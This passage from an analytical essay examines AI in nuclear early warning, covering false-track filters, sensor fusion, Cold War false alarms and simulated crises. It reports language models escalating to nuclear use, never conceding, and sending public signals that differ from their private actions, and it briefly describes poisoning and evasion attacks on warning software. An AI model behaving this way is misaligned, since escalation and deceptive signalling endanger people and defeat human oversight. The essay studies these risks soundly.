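SciTec advertises FORGE mainly for its sensitivity, its ability to find more and stealthier threats sooner. Greater sensitivity works against the filter, because more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, as John Stengel, who directed the Northrop work, told C4ISRNET. The satellites that will follow SBIRS should be more sensitive still. If they produced five times as many false tracks, the number per real launch would rise from 1,200 to 6,000. A filter that removed 80 percent of those would leave operators with 1,200 again, so they would see no improvement.

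### False tracks and false reports of attack

Operators dismiss almost everything they see because false tracks far outnumber real launches. At 1,200 false tracks per real launch, a track picked at random has less than a 0.1 percent chance of being a missile. At 240, the chance is only 0.4 percent. To reach even odds at the higher ratio, a filter would have to remove more than 99.9 percent of the false tracks while keeping the real ones.

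Operators routinely discard false tracks without needing to tell anyone outside the operations room. A false report of attack, which has passed the first checks and reached senior officers or leaders, is much rarer and much more dangerous. Cold War figures give an idea of the difference in frequency. Kempkey and colleagues cite 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week, each of which someone had to assess. Hayes reproduces counts from the late 1970s and early 1980s, when only six events led to a threat assessment conference, a meeting of senior commanders about a possible attack. No comparable figures are public today.

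Glare and fires produce many of the false tracks, but equipment failures have caused several of the serious false alarms, so an 80 percent cut in false tracks may not cut false reports of attack by as much. Having fewer false tracks to check may give operators more time for ambiguous cases, but nobody has published a measurement of that benefit.

A real launch is also usually not an attack. Most are tests, satellite launches or strikes in regional wars, so the base rate for attacks is far lower still. Suppose that deliberate attacks have a 0.2 percent chance of happening each year (the invented figure used earlier for that route), that the sensors would catch every one, and that the system also produces a false report of attack once every ten years. When a report arrives, the chance that it is true is

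0.002 / (0.002 + 0.1) ≈ 2 percent.

If better software cut false reports tenfold, to one a century, the chance that a report was real would rise to only about 17 percent. An attack is more likely during a severe crisis, so a report is more likely to be real then, but leaders will also more readily believe a false one.

### When trust grows faster than accuracy

As in the earlier formula, the yearly rate of mistaken launches is the number of false attack reports per year times the chance that leaders act on one. Better software should reduce the number of false reports but may make leaders more likely to act on those that remain, because people trust a system that is rarely wrong. The figures here are again invented.

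| Case | False attack reports a year | Chance that leaders act on one | Mistaken launches a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older software | 0.1 | 5% | 0.005 |
| Better software, equally cautious leaders | 0.01 | 5% | 0.0005 |
| Better software, trusting leaders | 0.01 | 60% | 0.006 |

In the last row, the software makes one-tenth as many errors as at the start, but the risk is a fifth higher. In general, if the number of false reports falls by a factor of *k* and the chance of acting on one grows by a factor of *m*, the rate of mistaken launches changes by a factor of *m*/*k*. The risk therefore rises whenever *m* is larger than *k*.

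Sixty percent is extreme, and it is hard to imagine a president launching that readily on sensor data in peacetime. The jump from 5 percent is also much larger than any effect that experiments on automation bias could establish for heads of state. But an increase from 0.1 percent to 1.2 percent would also cancel a tenfold improvement.

Greater trust in warning software can raise the risk only so far, because leaders cannot act on more than 100 percent of reports. If they would now act on 5 percent, they can become at most twenty times as likely to act, so software that cut false reports by more than a factor of 20 would reduce the risk even if leaders trusted it completely. If they would now act on 1 percent, the software would have to cut false reports by more than a factor of 100. The more skeptical leaders are now, the more the software must reduce false reports to keep complete trust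 from raising the risk.

The gain can also disappear even if no one trusts the system more. Suppose that nine in ten of the old false reports were too implausible for any leader to act on, and that leaders would have acted on half of the rest. The overall chance of acting on a false report is then the same 5 percent. If the AI removes only the implausible reports, false reports fall by 90 percent, but the chance of acting on a remaining one rises to 50 percent, and mistaken launches stay at 0.005 a year. The number of false alarms is therefore not enough to judge whether a warning system has become safer, and whether the software removes the convincing ones matters more.

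### Faulty equipment and independent sensors

A failed component in the warning system itself may generate signals that look just like a missile, and a classifier trained on missile tracks would have no basis for rejecting them. Software that learns what a healthy sensor's readings look like can help by flagging unusual patterns. Agahi counts this among AI's more useful contributions. The Aerospace Corporation (2024), a nonprofit that advises the US government on space, describes a tool that uses several models to analyze satellites' health data and distinguish real anomalies from false positives, and that learns from operators' corrections. The tool looks for threats to satellites, not false attack warnings, but its method applies to both. The method also meets more of Lin's conditions for lower-risk uses than most warning software does, because engineers can usually inspect the equipment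 and find out whether the alert was right.

The older protection is to check a warning against a second sensor that works differently. The United States calls for "dual phenomenology," which means an infrared satellite and a radar must both detect the attack. A sunlit cloud can mislead the satellite but doesn't return a radar echo like a warhead's, and a radar fault doesn't produce the hot plume that the satellite detects.

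This protection depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose again that the satellites produce one false attack report every ten years. If a tenth of these reports have a cause that also affects the radar, such as an error in shared software, those shared causes produce 0.01 doubly confirmed false reports a year. If the radar would wrongly confirm one in a thousand of the others, coincidences add only about 0.0001 a year. Nearly all the remaining risk therefore comes from shared causes. Doubling their share would roughly double the total, while making either sensor more accurate would barely change it.

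AI could increase that share, because one of its main attractions is fusion, which combines data from many sensors into a single judgment. Richter and Tom, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think this is happening in China. They find that Chinese researchers hope AI will distinguish real attacks from false alarms without slowing the response, and they identify several military-affiliated studies that merge measurements from different sensors into one output. An officer who receives only the merged output may be unable to tell whether two sensors detected the missile or one detected it very clearly. SIPRI (2026) also reports that China has built AI for decision-making and situational awareness into radars and early-warning platforms.

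Richter and Tom infer policy from technical papers, which is risky, and they acknowledge that it is hard to know whether China requires confirmation by two kinds of sensor. They say they would change their minds if, for example, evidence showed that fused results are only advisory or that separate algorithms assess each type of sensor. The United States is also moving toward fusion. FORGE will eventually take in data from ground radars as well as satellites, so that operators can match a SBIRS detection to a radar track. This can be an improvement as long as operators can still see the two detections as separate pieces of evidence.

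### Training for an attack that has never happened

Warning software can be trained on decades of satellite data from missile tests, space launches and regional wars, and Northrop trained its filter on historical SBIRS tracks. But there is no such data from a nuclear missile attack. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warns that AI could therefore fail in a real attack, and Horowitz makes a similar point about learning from simulations.

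The lack of data from real attacks is a modest problem for software that decides whether a bright moving object is a missile, because a missile burns much the same way in an attack as in a test. It is a severe problem for software that decides whether an attack is under way. Its training examples would be based on people's assumptions about how an enemy would begin, including how many missiles it would fire and at which targets. A model may reproduce those assumptions accurately and score well on more simulations built the same way, but its confidence would be a poor guide when it faced an attack that nobody had imagined or an unusual but harmless event.

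Even the easier task needs constant maintenance. Stengel said that his team must add new weapons to the training scenarios as other countries develop them. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, worries that a system could mistake unfamiliar atmospheric phenomena for missiles, or missiles for meteors. Rare natural events are especially difficult because the training data contain few of them.

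An opponent might also deceive the software. The European Leadership Network distinguishes between poisoning (tampering with the training data so that the model learns the wrong pattern) and evasion (exploiting a weakness in a finished model so that it misidentifies its input). A state planning an attack would want to hide its missiles. It would rarely want to fake an attack by its own forces, since the victim might retaliate, but a third party hoping to set two rivals against each other might. Hiding or faking an attack is harder when it requires fooling satellites and radars at the same time and in consistent ways, which is another reason to keep the two systems separate.

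AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists AI's vulnerability to deception and the lack of training data among the reasons no government is likely to hand launch decisions to a machine. Both weaknesses also affect a person who relies on an AI model's warning, and that person may know less about them than the engineers who built the model.

### Missed launches

Any filter that discards tracks may discard the track of a real missile. Under Strategic Command's instruction, failing to report a real missile is a "mission failure," while reporting an event that did not happen is a "false report," which the operators must cancel. Crews therefore have a strong reason to report when in doubt.

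Descriptions of the Northrop filter differ on what happens to a doubtful track. Stengel said the system would mark an object as probably not a missile but still show it to an operator, who would decide. The Space Force, however, described a significant reduction in the false events shown to operators. If operators still see every track, the software only advises them, and the work it saves depends on how quickly they accept its advice. If they see only a fifth of the false tracks, the software has discarded the rest without human review. That is probably fine for obvious glare, but it makes the cutoff an important safety setting, and someone should regularly check a sample of the discarded tracks.

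Where a country sets the cutoff should depend on its nuclear posture. A country with a secure second strike can wait for confirmation of an early signal, because it could still retaliate after an attack. One that plans to launch on warning has more to lose from a missed attack and will tolerate more false alarms. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, whose writers were mainly worried about missed detections, unlike American military analysts. One would expect this preference if China is moving toward launch on warning, and AI designed around it could make false alarms more common.

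The United States also accepts more false reports for shorter-range missiles. Commanders in a war zone may have only minutes to get troops under cover, so the instruction puts speed ahead of certainty, a policy called "assured" warning. A false alarm that sends soldiers to a shelter does little harm. But Hayes points out that the theater and strategic warning systems share satellites and ground stations, so an error that is tolerable in the theater system could reach the strategic one. As a safeguard, an operator in the theater system must take two separate actions to release a missile report in peacetime, but the site commander may allow a single action in a crisis or war.

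### Five seconds to display, and minutes to decide

The Pentagon's plan to combine sensor and intelligence data, mentioned earlier, involves much more than filtering tracks. In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit issued its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* request, which asks companies for software that also takes in live video and classified reports and produces one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. New data must appear within five seconds of arriving, and preferably within two. The software must produce displays for people and feed automated command-and-control systems directly. Its alerts should work with an analyst in the loop, with a human on the loop, or in automated workflows.

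*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project mainly as help for missile defense, where feeding its output directly to other machines makes sense because an interceptor may have very little time. The request covers space and missile threats in general and gives the software no role in nuclear decisions. It sensibly requires outputs to include confidence scores, transparent reasoning and a record of where the data came from, which could let an officer see whether satellites and radars really agree. The government also wants documentation of the training and test data. But it counts the ability to generate or use synthetic data as an advantage, and a confidence score learned from synthetic attacks has all the problems of simulated training.

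The larger risk is that nuclear commanders come to rely on a fast, impressive picture of a possible attack that was made for missile defense, without anyone deciding that they should. The two missions already share sensors, so this could happen without any new connection to a weapon.

Faster assessment can still reduce nuclear risk if leaders use the time it saves. In the earlier example of a 30-minute missile flight, the leader had at most 15 minutes to decide. If AI halved the 8 minutes spent on assessment, the leader would have up to 19, perhaps enough to wait for data from another radar or to call the other capital. But software cannot supply every kind of evidence sooner, because a radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon.

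Saving the same four minutes makes a mistaken launch possible in the example of a missile arriving from a nearby submarine in 12 minutes. Without faster assessment, the steps alone take 15 minutes, so a leader who followed them could not launch before the missile was due and would learn that the warning was false when no explosion came. With faster assessment, the steps take 11 minutes, leaving one minute in which the leader could launch by mistake.

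## Testing AI against the Cold War near misses

Past false alarms help test these arguments because investigators worked out, at least roughly, what failed and who noticed. An analyst can imagine an AI system in place of an old component and ask whether the incident would have gone better. Four incidents are well enough known for this: American alarms in 1979 and 1980, a Soviet one in 1983, and a Russian one in 1995, a few years after the Cold War ended.

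### How to replay a false alarm

The analyst first builds a minute-by-minute timeline of what the sensors detected, what each screen showed, and what each officer knew and did. Then the analyst replaces one component with an AI version and keeps everything else the same. That component could be the software that classifies detections, the link that carries warnings to other command posts, or the display that officers read. The analyst asks whether the alarm would still occur, whether anyone would catch the error, and how long that would take. Delay matters even when nobody is close to launching, because officers start taking precautions before they finish checking, and an opponent may mistake those precautions for preparations to attack.

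Hindsight can easily bias these tests. Anyone who knows that sunlight on clouds caused a false alarm can imagine software that recognizes it. A fair test gives the AI only data that its developers could have had before the incident. It also compares the AI with the simplest conventional fix, since catching an error that a few lines of ordinary code would have caught shows no advantage for AI.

### NORAD's test data, 1979

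On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives the familiar explanation that a technician had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), based on declassified documents, calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion. Staff were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

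In *NORAD False Alarm*, the White House aide Odom (1979) passed on Defense Secretary Harold Brown's written explanation for President Jimmy Carter. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false. But the satellites and some of the radars also sent data directly to the Pentagon's command center and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Within a minute, officers there noticed that NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, while radars that were working normally detected none. Senior officers conferred and dismissed the warning in less than six minutes. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post, without him aboard, took off during the alarm, but no nuclear-armed aircraft moved.

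Accounts of the timing differ. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to rule out an attack. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway," but this is hard to reconcile with Brown's memo.

Software that checked every missile on the display against sensor detections would have helped, and it would not have needed AI. The alarm would still have appeared, but with a notice that no sensor supported it, and officers might have dismissed it in seconds.

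A classifier that received the simulated data would have made things worse. The simulation was meant to resemble an attack, so the better the classifier was at recognizing attacks, the more confidently it would have reported a mass raid. The danger would have been even greater if SAC and the Pentagon had received only a fused picture from NORAD, because their officers found the contradictions by comparing NORAD's display with their own sensor data.

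This kind of mistake was common. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) describes a Soviet radar commander who ran his combat computer in training mode for a visiting party official in January 1978 without telling his superiors. A simulated Chinese attack appeared at every higher command center, and officers called off the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact. Another Soviet alarm followed in March 1979, when the system treated a calibration trajectory as real. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) covers two American cases on consecutive days in March 1980. In one, a radar's computer matched a simulated target to a real one. In the other, an operator in Australia set a switch to the wrong position.

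That makes five known cases in 26 months, and the last two came less than four months after Brown told Carter that a new rule had made a recurrence impossible. The rule did help by requiring advance notice of tests. In the Australian case, everyone involved knew that a test was under way and recognized the error at once. A classifier that judges data by their resemblance to an attack offers no protection against this failure. NORAD eventually responded by moving testing to a separate facility, which cost $16 million according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). It had asked for a separate test computer before the 1979 alarm but had not received the money.

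### The failed chip, 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to confirm the lines were working. The messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. Senators Hart and Goldwater reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that a faulty chip had randomly replaced some zeros with 2s.

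At about 2:25 a.m. Washington time on June 3, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs what followed:

- **2:27:** SAC's duty controller sends the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
- **2:28:** NORAD declares all clear. SAC's display also clears around this time, and the crews shut down the engines but stay aboard.
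- **2:31:** SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles.
- **2:37:** The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles. The duty officer there calls a conference two minutes later.
- **2:40:** NORAD assesses the data as false.
- **2:49:** The Pentagon's duty officer brings in more senior officers anyway, and an airborne command post takes off in the Pacific.
- **2:58:** SAC ends its alert.

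Officers had three reasons to disbelieve the displays, according to Hart and Goldwater. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

An anomaly detector like those described earlier for faulty equipment could have helped here if trained on NORAD's normal messages. The NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* lists sudden large counts, such as 200 or 2,000, as a feature of all the alarms the chip caused. One of these alarms came on May 28, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the display at the Pentagon's backup center showed 9,000. NORAD began investigating but did not find the fault before the June alarms. A detector that located it on May 28 would have prevented them.

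Conventional checks could have caught the same errors as an AI detector. After the incidents, NORAD added programs that compared each outgoing message with the data behind it. It also gave its own staff their first display of what the other command posts were receiving. With those checks in place, an AI detector would add much less.

Better detection would also have saved little time. NORAD knew the warning was false about three minutes after the first false reading, yet SAC's alert continued for another 30 minutes. On June 6 the chip failed again while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the error. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, and it ended that alert 13 minutes after the conference had closed. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack, so the delay came from the procedures more than from a lack of information.

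AI could have made this incident worse by making the data look more plausible. The numbers were easy to distrust because they were visibly random. A program that turned them into a map of incoming missiles, or reconciled the different counts into one best estimate, would have removed two of the three clues. The 2023 reconstruction also notes that if a sophisticated algorithm produces the display, calling NORAD may not help, because NORAD may not know how the algorithm reached its result.

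### The Oko satellites and Petrov, 1983

The Soviet early-warning satellite system, Oko, already relied on a computer to determine whether a missile had been launched. On the night of September 26, 1983, the computer reported a launch from the United States and, within minutes, several more. Podvig writes that the alarm apparently went up the entire chain of command automatically. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But the satellite's images did not confirm a launch, and the officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported that the alarm was false.

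Petrov thought a surprise attack unlikely and did not believe the United States would begin one with so few missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites. According to Physics Today, ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. An analysis on the website of Moscow's Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies suggests how this happened. The satellite viewed the American missile fields from a very low angle so that the atmosphere would absorb background sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite.

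A modern classifier could have rejected this signal if its training data had included such reflections. But the Soviet Union had formally commissioned Oko only in December 1982, so this was the system's first autumn in service. A classifier trained only on data collected since then would have had no examples from an autumn equinox, and might well have classified the reflections as launches because they resembled launches more than anything else in its training data.

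Repeated detections could then have made the software overconfident. Suppose each detection has a 1 percent chance of being false. If the software treated five detections as independent, it would put the chance that all five were false at one in 10 billion. Since a single alignment of the sun caused all five, the true chance would be close to 1 percent.

A program that calculated where reflections were possible and warned the crew about those areas would have been more useful than a classifier. It would have needed only the positions of the sun and the satellite, not examples of earlier false alarms. The alarm might still have sounded, but the crew would have had an explanation ready. The Soviet Union apparently chose a different solution and began using a satellite in another orbit as a backup the following year. A reflection that blinds one satellite is unlikely to reach another that views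 the same place from a different angle.

Petrov's distrust of the system is harder to reproduce. Podvig argues that false alarms did not escalate partly because Soviet warning equipment had a poor reputation. Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position might leave the judgment to the machine. This would be more likely the more reliable the machine had been, which is the trade-off between trust and accuracy described earlier.

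### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On January 25, 1995, Norway launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya to study the upper atmosphere. A Russian radar on the Kola Peninsula detected it and apparently raised an alarm. Unlike in the other three cases, there was a real rocket. It was much larger than anything launched from Andøya before, and it headed toward the North Pole, reaching an altitude of about 1,500 kilometers. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar's operators.

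Accounts differ on what happened next. President Boris Yeltsin said the following day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, a terminal of the command system, to talk to military leaders. Podvig doubts it. No well-informed source without a stake in the story has confirmed it, and there is some evidence that, the day after the launch, officials showed Yeltsin how the terminal worked. It is also unclear who decided that the rocket was harmless, and when.

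Software that compares launch notices with radar tracks would have been a good remedy, because it could have explained the rocket within seconds of its detection. Modern language models could do this across languages and formats, and an officer could check the match by reading the notice. But the software would have been useless if the office that received the notice had never entered it into a shared system. Norway improved its notification procedures after the incident, which addressed the problem more directly.

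A classifier trained only on the smaller Andøya rockets might instead have labeled this one a submarine-launched missile. Software that automatically dismissed any launch matching a notice could miss a real attack, since an attacker could announce a research flight and then launch a missile.

### Results of the replays

The table gives judgments based on published accounts, not results from running AI on the original data.

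| Incident | What went wrong | What stopped it | AI that would have helped | AI that could have made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD test data, 1979 | Simulated attack reached the live display | Satellites and radars showed no attack | Tracing displayed missiles to sensors: alarm appears, caught in seconds instead of minutes | Classifier that recognizes the realistic simulation and confirms it |
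| NORAD chip, 1980 | Chip put random 2s into routine messages | No sensor data; erratic and conflicting numbers | Anomaly detector: June alarms prevented if it finds the fault on May 28; otherwise little time saved | Display that turns random numbers into a coherent attack |
| Oko satellites, 1983 | Software took reflected sunlight for launches | Images did not confirm launches; Petrov doubted the system | Reflection forecast: alarm may arise, caught sooner | Classifier with no experience of such reflections and a record that discourages doubt |
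| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Launch notice probably did not reach radar operators | Unclear | Matching notices to tracks: detection remains, explained in seconds if the notice is available | Classifier that labels an unfamiliar rocket a submarine-launched missile |

The helpful versions of AI mostly check where data came from or look for an innocent explanation, and officers can verify the results, while the harmful versions interpret the data and give officers a conclusion. Conventional measures could have fixed much of what went wrong in all four incidents, so the replays support only a modest claim about AI's benefits. Its potential to do harm is easier to show, at least for systems that replace the separate evidence officers used to catch the errors.

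### How close the incidents came to war

Hart and Goldwater denied that the June 1980 alarms had brought the United States close to nuclear war. They thought starting the bombers' engines was a prudent way to protect the aircraft, and pointed out that senior leaders would have had to take many more steps before an attack. Brown likewise found the handling of the 1979 alarm reassuring.

Others were more worried. After the 1980 alarms, Brown himself told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious." In 1985 GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had complained to Carter in 1979 that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger." Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the outcome could have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time, or if relations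 had been in crisis.

By the fall of 1979, the US war plan also included an option for launch on warning, officially called "launch under attack." According to the National Security Archive (2019), Odom opposed relying on it because he thought the warning systems were not good enough to establish that American missiles were under attack. Bruce Blair, who studied nuclear command systems, believed the option weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation.

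The best-known story about the 1979 false alarm is weak evidence for either side. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote in his memoir that national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was a minute from calling President Carter when he learned the alarm was false. In Gates's account, callers reported first 250 missiles, then 2,200. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 9, but its documents put the number of missiles reported that day at 1,400.

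The popular version of 1983 also exaggerates how much depended on one man. The Arms Control Association repeats Petrov's account that he refused to pass the alert to Moscow, but Podvig thinks it had probably gone there automatically. Soviet procedure called for leaders to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering retaliation. Until then, they were likely to issue at most a "preliminary command," which enabled the launch system to transmit an order but did not order a launch. There is no sign that they issued one in 1983 or 1995.

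The evidence better supports the reassuring accounts of how near anyone came to launching. No president took part in a conference about any of the American alarms, and the Soviet system could receive a false warning without retaliating. But Sagan's argument is about what the same fault could cause in worse circumstances, and none of this evidence rules that out. Not every country can count on the Soviet safeguard, either. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use after Russia receives reliable data on a missile launch against it or its allies. Podvig cautions that this may be meant to keep opponents uncertain, and that the actual procedures may not have changed much.

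### What the replays cannot settle

The fact that no alarm led to war is weak evidence of how dangerous each one was. Suppose there have been ten serious alarms. If each had a 1 percent chance of leading to war, the chance of getting through all ten would be about 90 percent. If each had a 10 percent chance, it would still be about 35 percent. Surviving all ten therefore favors the 1 percent estimate by less than three to one, which would not change the mind of anyone who already held a strong view.

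The choice of cases is also biased against automation. False alarms become famous when a person catches a machine's error, but nobody writes a history of the times software discarded a false track or corrected an officer's mistake. NORAD did not even record false messages from its own computers before June 1980, and its spokesmen could only estimate that they occurred two or three times a year. For Soviet incidents, Podvig relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semiofficial histories because almost no documents are available.

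Some alarms cannot be replayed because nobody is sure what caused them. On October 3, 1979, a West Coast radar reported "with high confidence" that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon, as Odom told Brzezinski that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). Odom found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). A falling Soviet space object was an obvious possible cause, but two days later Odom wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that further investigation had made this less likely. The radar's software should also have been able to tell such objects from missiles. A year later, Hart and Goldwater nevertheless blamed a falling rocket body. An analyst would recommend a better classifier if they accepted this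 explanation, but would not know what to train it on if they shared Odom's doubts.

All four of the main cases were false alarms, so a program that called every warning false would get a perfect score. Hart and Goldwater raised a related question when they asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data. A proper test would also have to include simulated attacks.

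Old incidents are also weaker evidence about current equipment. NORAD replaced the message format that let a faulty chip generate false missile warnings, and the United States has launched new generations of satellites. Yet GAO found in 1985 that NORAD was still reporting false events despite fixing known faults. AI could add failures that the old systems could not have had. If every command post used the same model, for example, the same error might appear at all of them at once, and officers would lose the conflicting displays that helped expose the 1980 error. Cold War incidents cannot show how often that would happen.

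The 2023 reconstruction of the June 1980 alarms is a thought experiment about what officers would have done with an AI-generated display. An actual experiment could show trained crews reconstructed displays, with each crew randomly assigned raw sensor data, an AI summary, or both. The crews would also face simulated attacks and would not know which incidents were historical. Researchers could then measure how often each group accepted a false alarm, how often it dismissed an attack, and how long it took to decide. The 1980 alarms would be the easiest to use because the declassified record includes the numbers on the screens almost minute by minute.

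## AI advice to leaders in a nuclear crisis

Even with perfect warning systems, leaders would have to decide what to do with incomplete facts and without knowing their opponent's next move. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy and his advisers had days to argue. Their recorded meetings lasted 43 hours, according to *AI Arms and Influence*, a February 2026 study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Peter W. Singer points out in his AI Frontiers article that many of the most dangerous American ideas came up in the first days and the group later dropped them. A president facing incoming missiles would have only minutes. AI could do some of the staff work faster and leave more of that time for argument, or it could just lead people to act sooner.

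### What decision support could add

During a crisis, a language model can summarize thousands of intelligence reports, diplomatic messages and public statements in seconds, far more than a staff could read, and flag the ones that conflict. It can also draft options that a leader who hears only about striking and waiting may overlook, such as sending a private message, withdrawing some forces, or quietly dispersing bombers to protect them without threatening anyone. It can argue the other side's case, for example by explaining how an American exercise would look to a Chinese general who fears a first strike. It can also translate and draft messages to a rival.

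An honest statement of uncertainty might be more useful than any of these. In the earlier example where better counterforce halved the surviving retaliation, striking first looked better once a leader thought an attack was more than 45 percent likely. Suppose the evidence supports anything from 20 to 60 percent, with 40 as the best guess. If a tool reports only that an attack is "quite possibly imminent," the leader could conclude that the likelihood is above 45 percent. Showing the range and the missing evidence that would narrow it gives the leader a reason to wait for that evidence.

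Researchers have barely tested these benefits. Most experiments have instead asked language models what a leader should do and counted how often the answer involves nuclear weapons.

### Payne's simulated crises

Two studies from 2024 started this line of work. Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented nations. Most of the models escalated, in sudden jumps that followed no reliable pattern. Some drifted into arms races, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed when details of the scenario changed. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

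Payne ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once. They chose from 30 actions, described only in words, ranging from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war.

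At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent), and 76 percent of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. In the one game without nuclear use, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signaling even as one slowly lost territory.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic attack | Reached full-scale nuclear war | Won, no deadline | Won, deadline |
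|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most under deadlines. In its four games against the other models without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every time. In its eight games against them with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six. On Payne's scale, tactical nuclear use starts at 450 and full-scale war is 1,000. The median of GPT-5.2's highest moves rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, while Claude's stayed around 850 in both conditions. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, as Payne acknowledges, so the storyline may explain part of the difference. Even so, testing GPT-5.2 only in the games without deadlines would have made it look very cautious.

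Eight of the 30 available actions were accommodating, ranging from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model ever chose one, whether it was winning or losing. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7 percent of choices. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

The models also misread each other, which matters for the hope that AI could explain an opponent's thinking. In one game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of 12. It noted that GPT-5.2 had not carried out a nuclear threat and concluded that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. Gemini once wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be cover for a real strike, but still predicted that it would not strike.

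The rules of the game explain some of this aggression. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a large enough lead won the game. Mutual destruction ended a game only if both sides chose full-scale war on the same turn. A real leader who won this way might have no country left. The LessWrong post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticizes another rule, under which random accidents could make a nuclear-level action more extreme but never less. This is a fair objection to the count of full-scale wars, since accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's and only Gemini's was deliberate. But the accident rule can't explain why no model chose to concede.

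### The CSIS and Scale AI benchmark

In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the AI company Scale AI, published a much larger test with a much simpler task. Two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The other 75 cover arms control, stopping another state from getting nuclear weapons, and deciding whether to build them, with 25 scenarios on each. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision and added sentences that raised the pressure. This produced 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models each answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

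An escalation prompt offered five choices in random order: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, use of conventional force, a threat of nuclear force, and use of nuclear force. Baidu's ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use least often, in 8 percent of its answers, and GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did so most often, in 23 percent. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never chose it. Gemini recommended both nuclear use and no escalation more often than any other model, so a single average would misrepresent its answers.

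These percentages are shares of individual answers, so they can't be compared directly with Payne's 95 percent, which is a share of whole games. Payne's average game had about 16 turns, or some 31 choices by the two sides together. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include at least one such choice. For 95 percent of games to include one, the chance per choice would have to be about 9 percent. So the models in Payne's games were more willing to use nuclear weapons, as one would expect under rules that rewarded escalation, but the gap per choice is far smaller than the gap between the headline figures.

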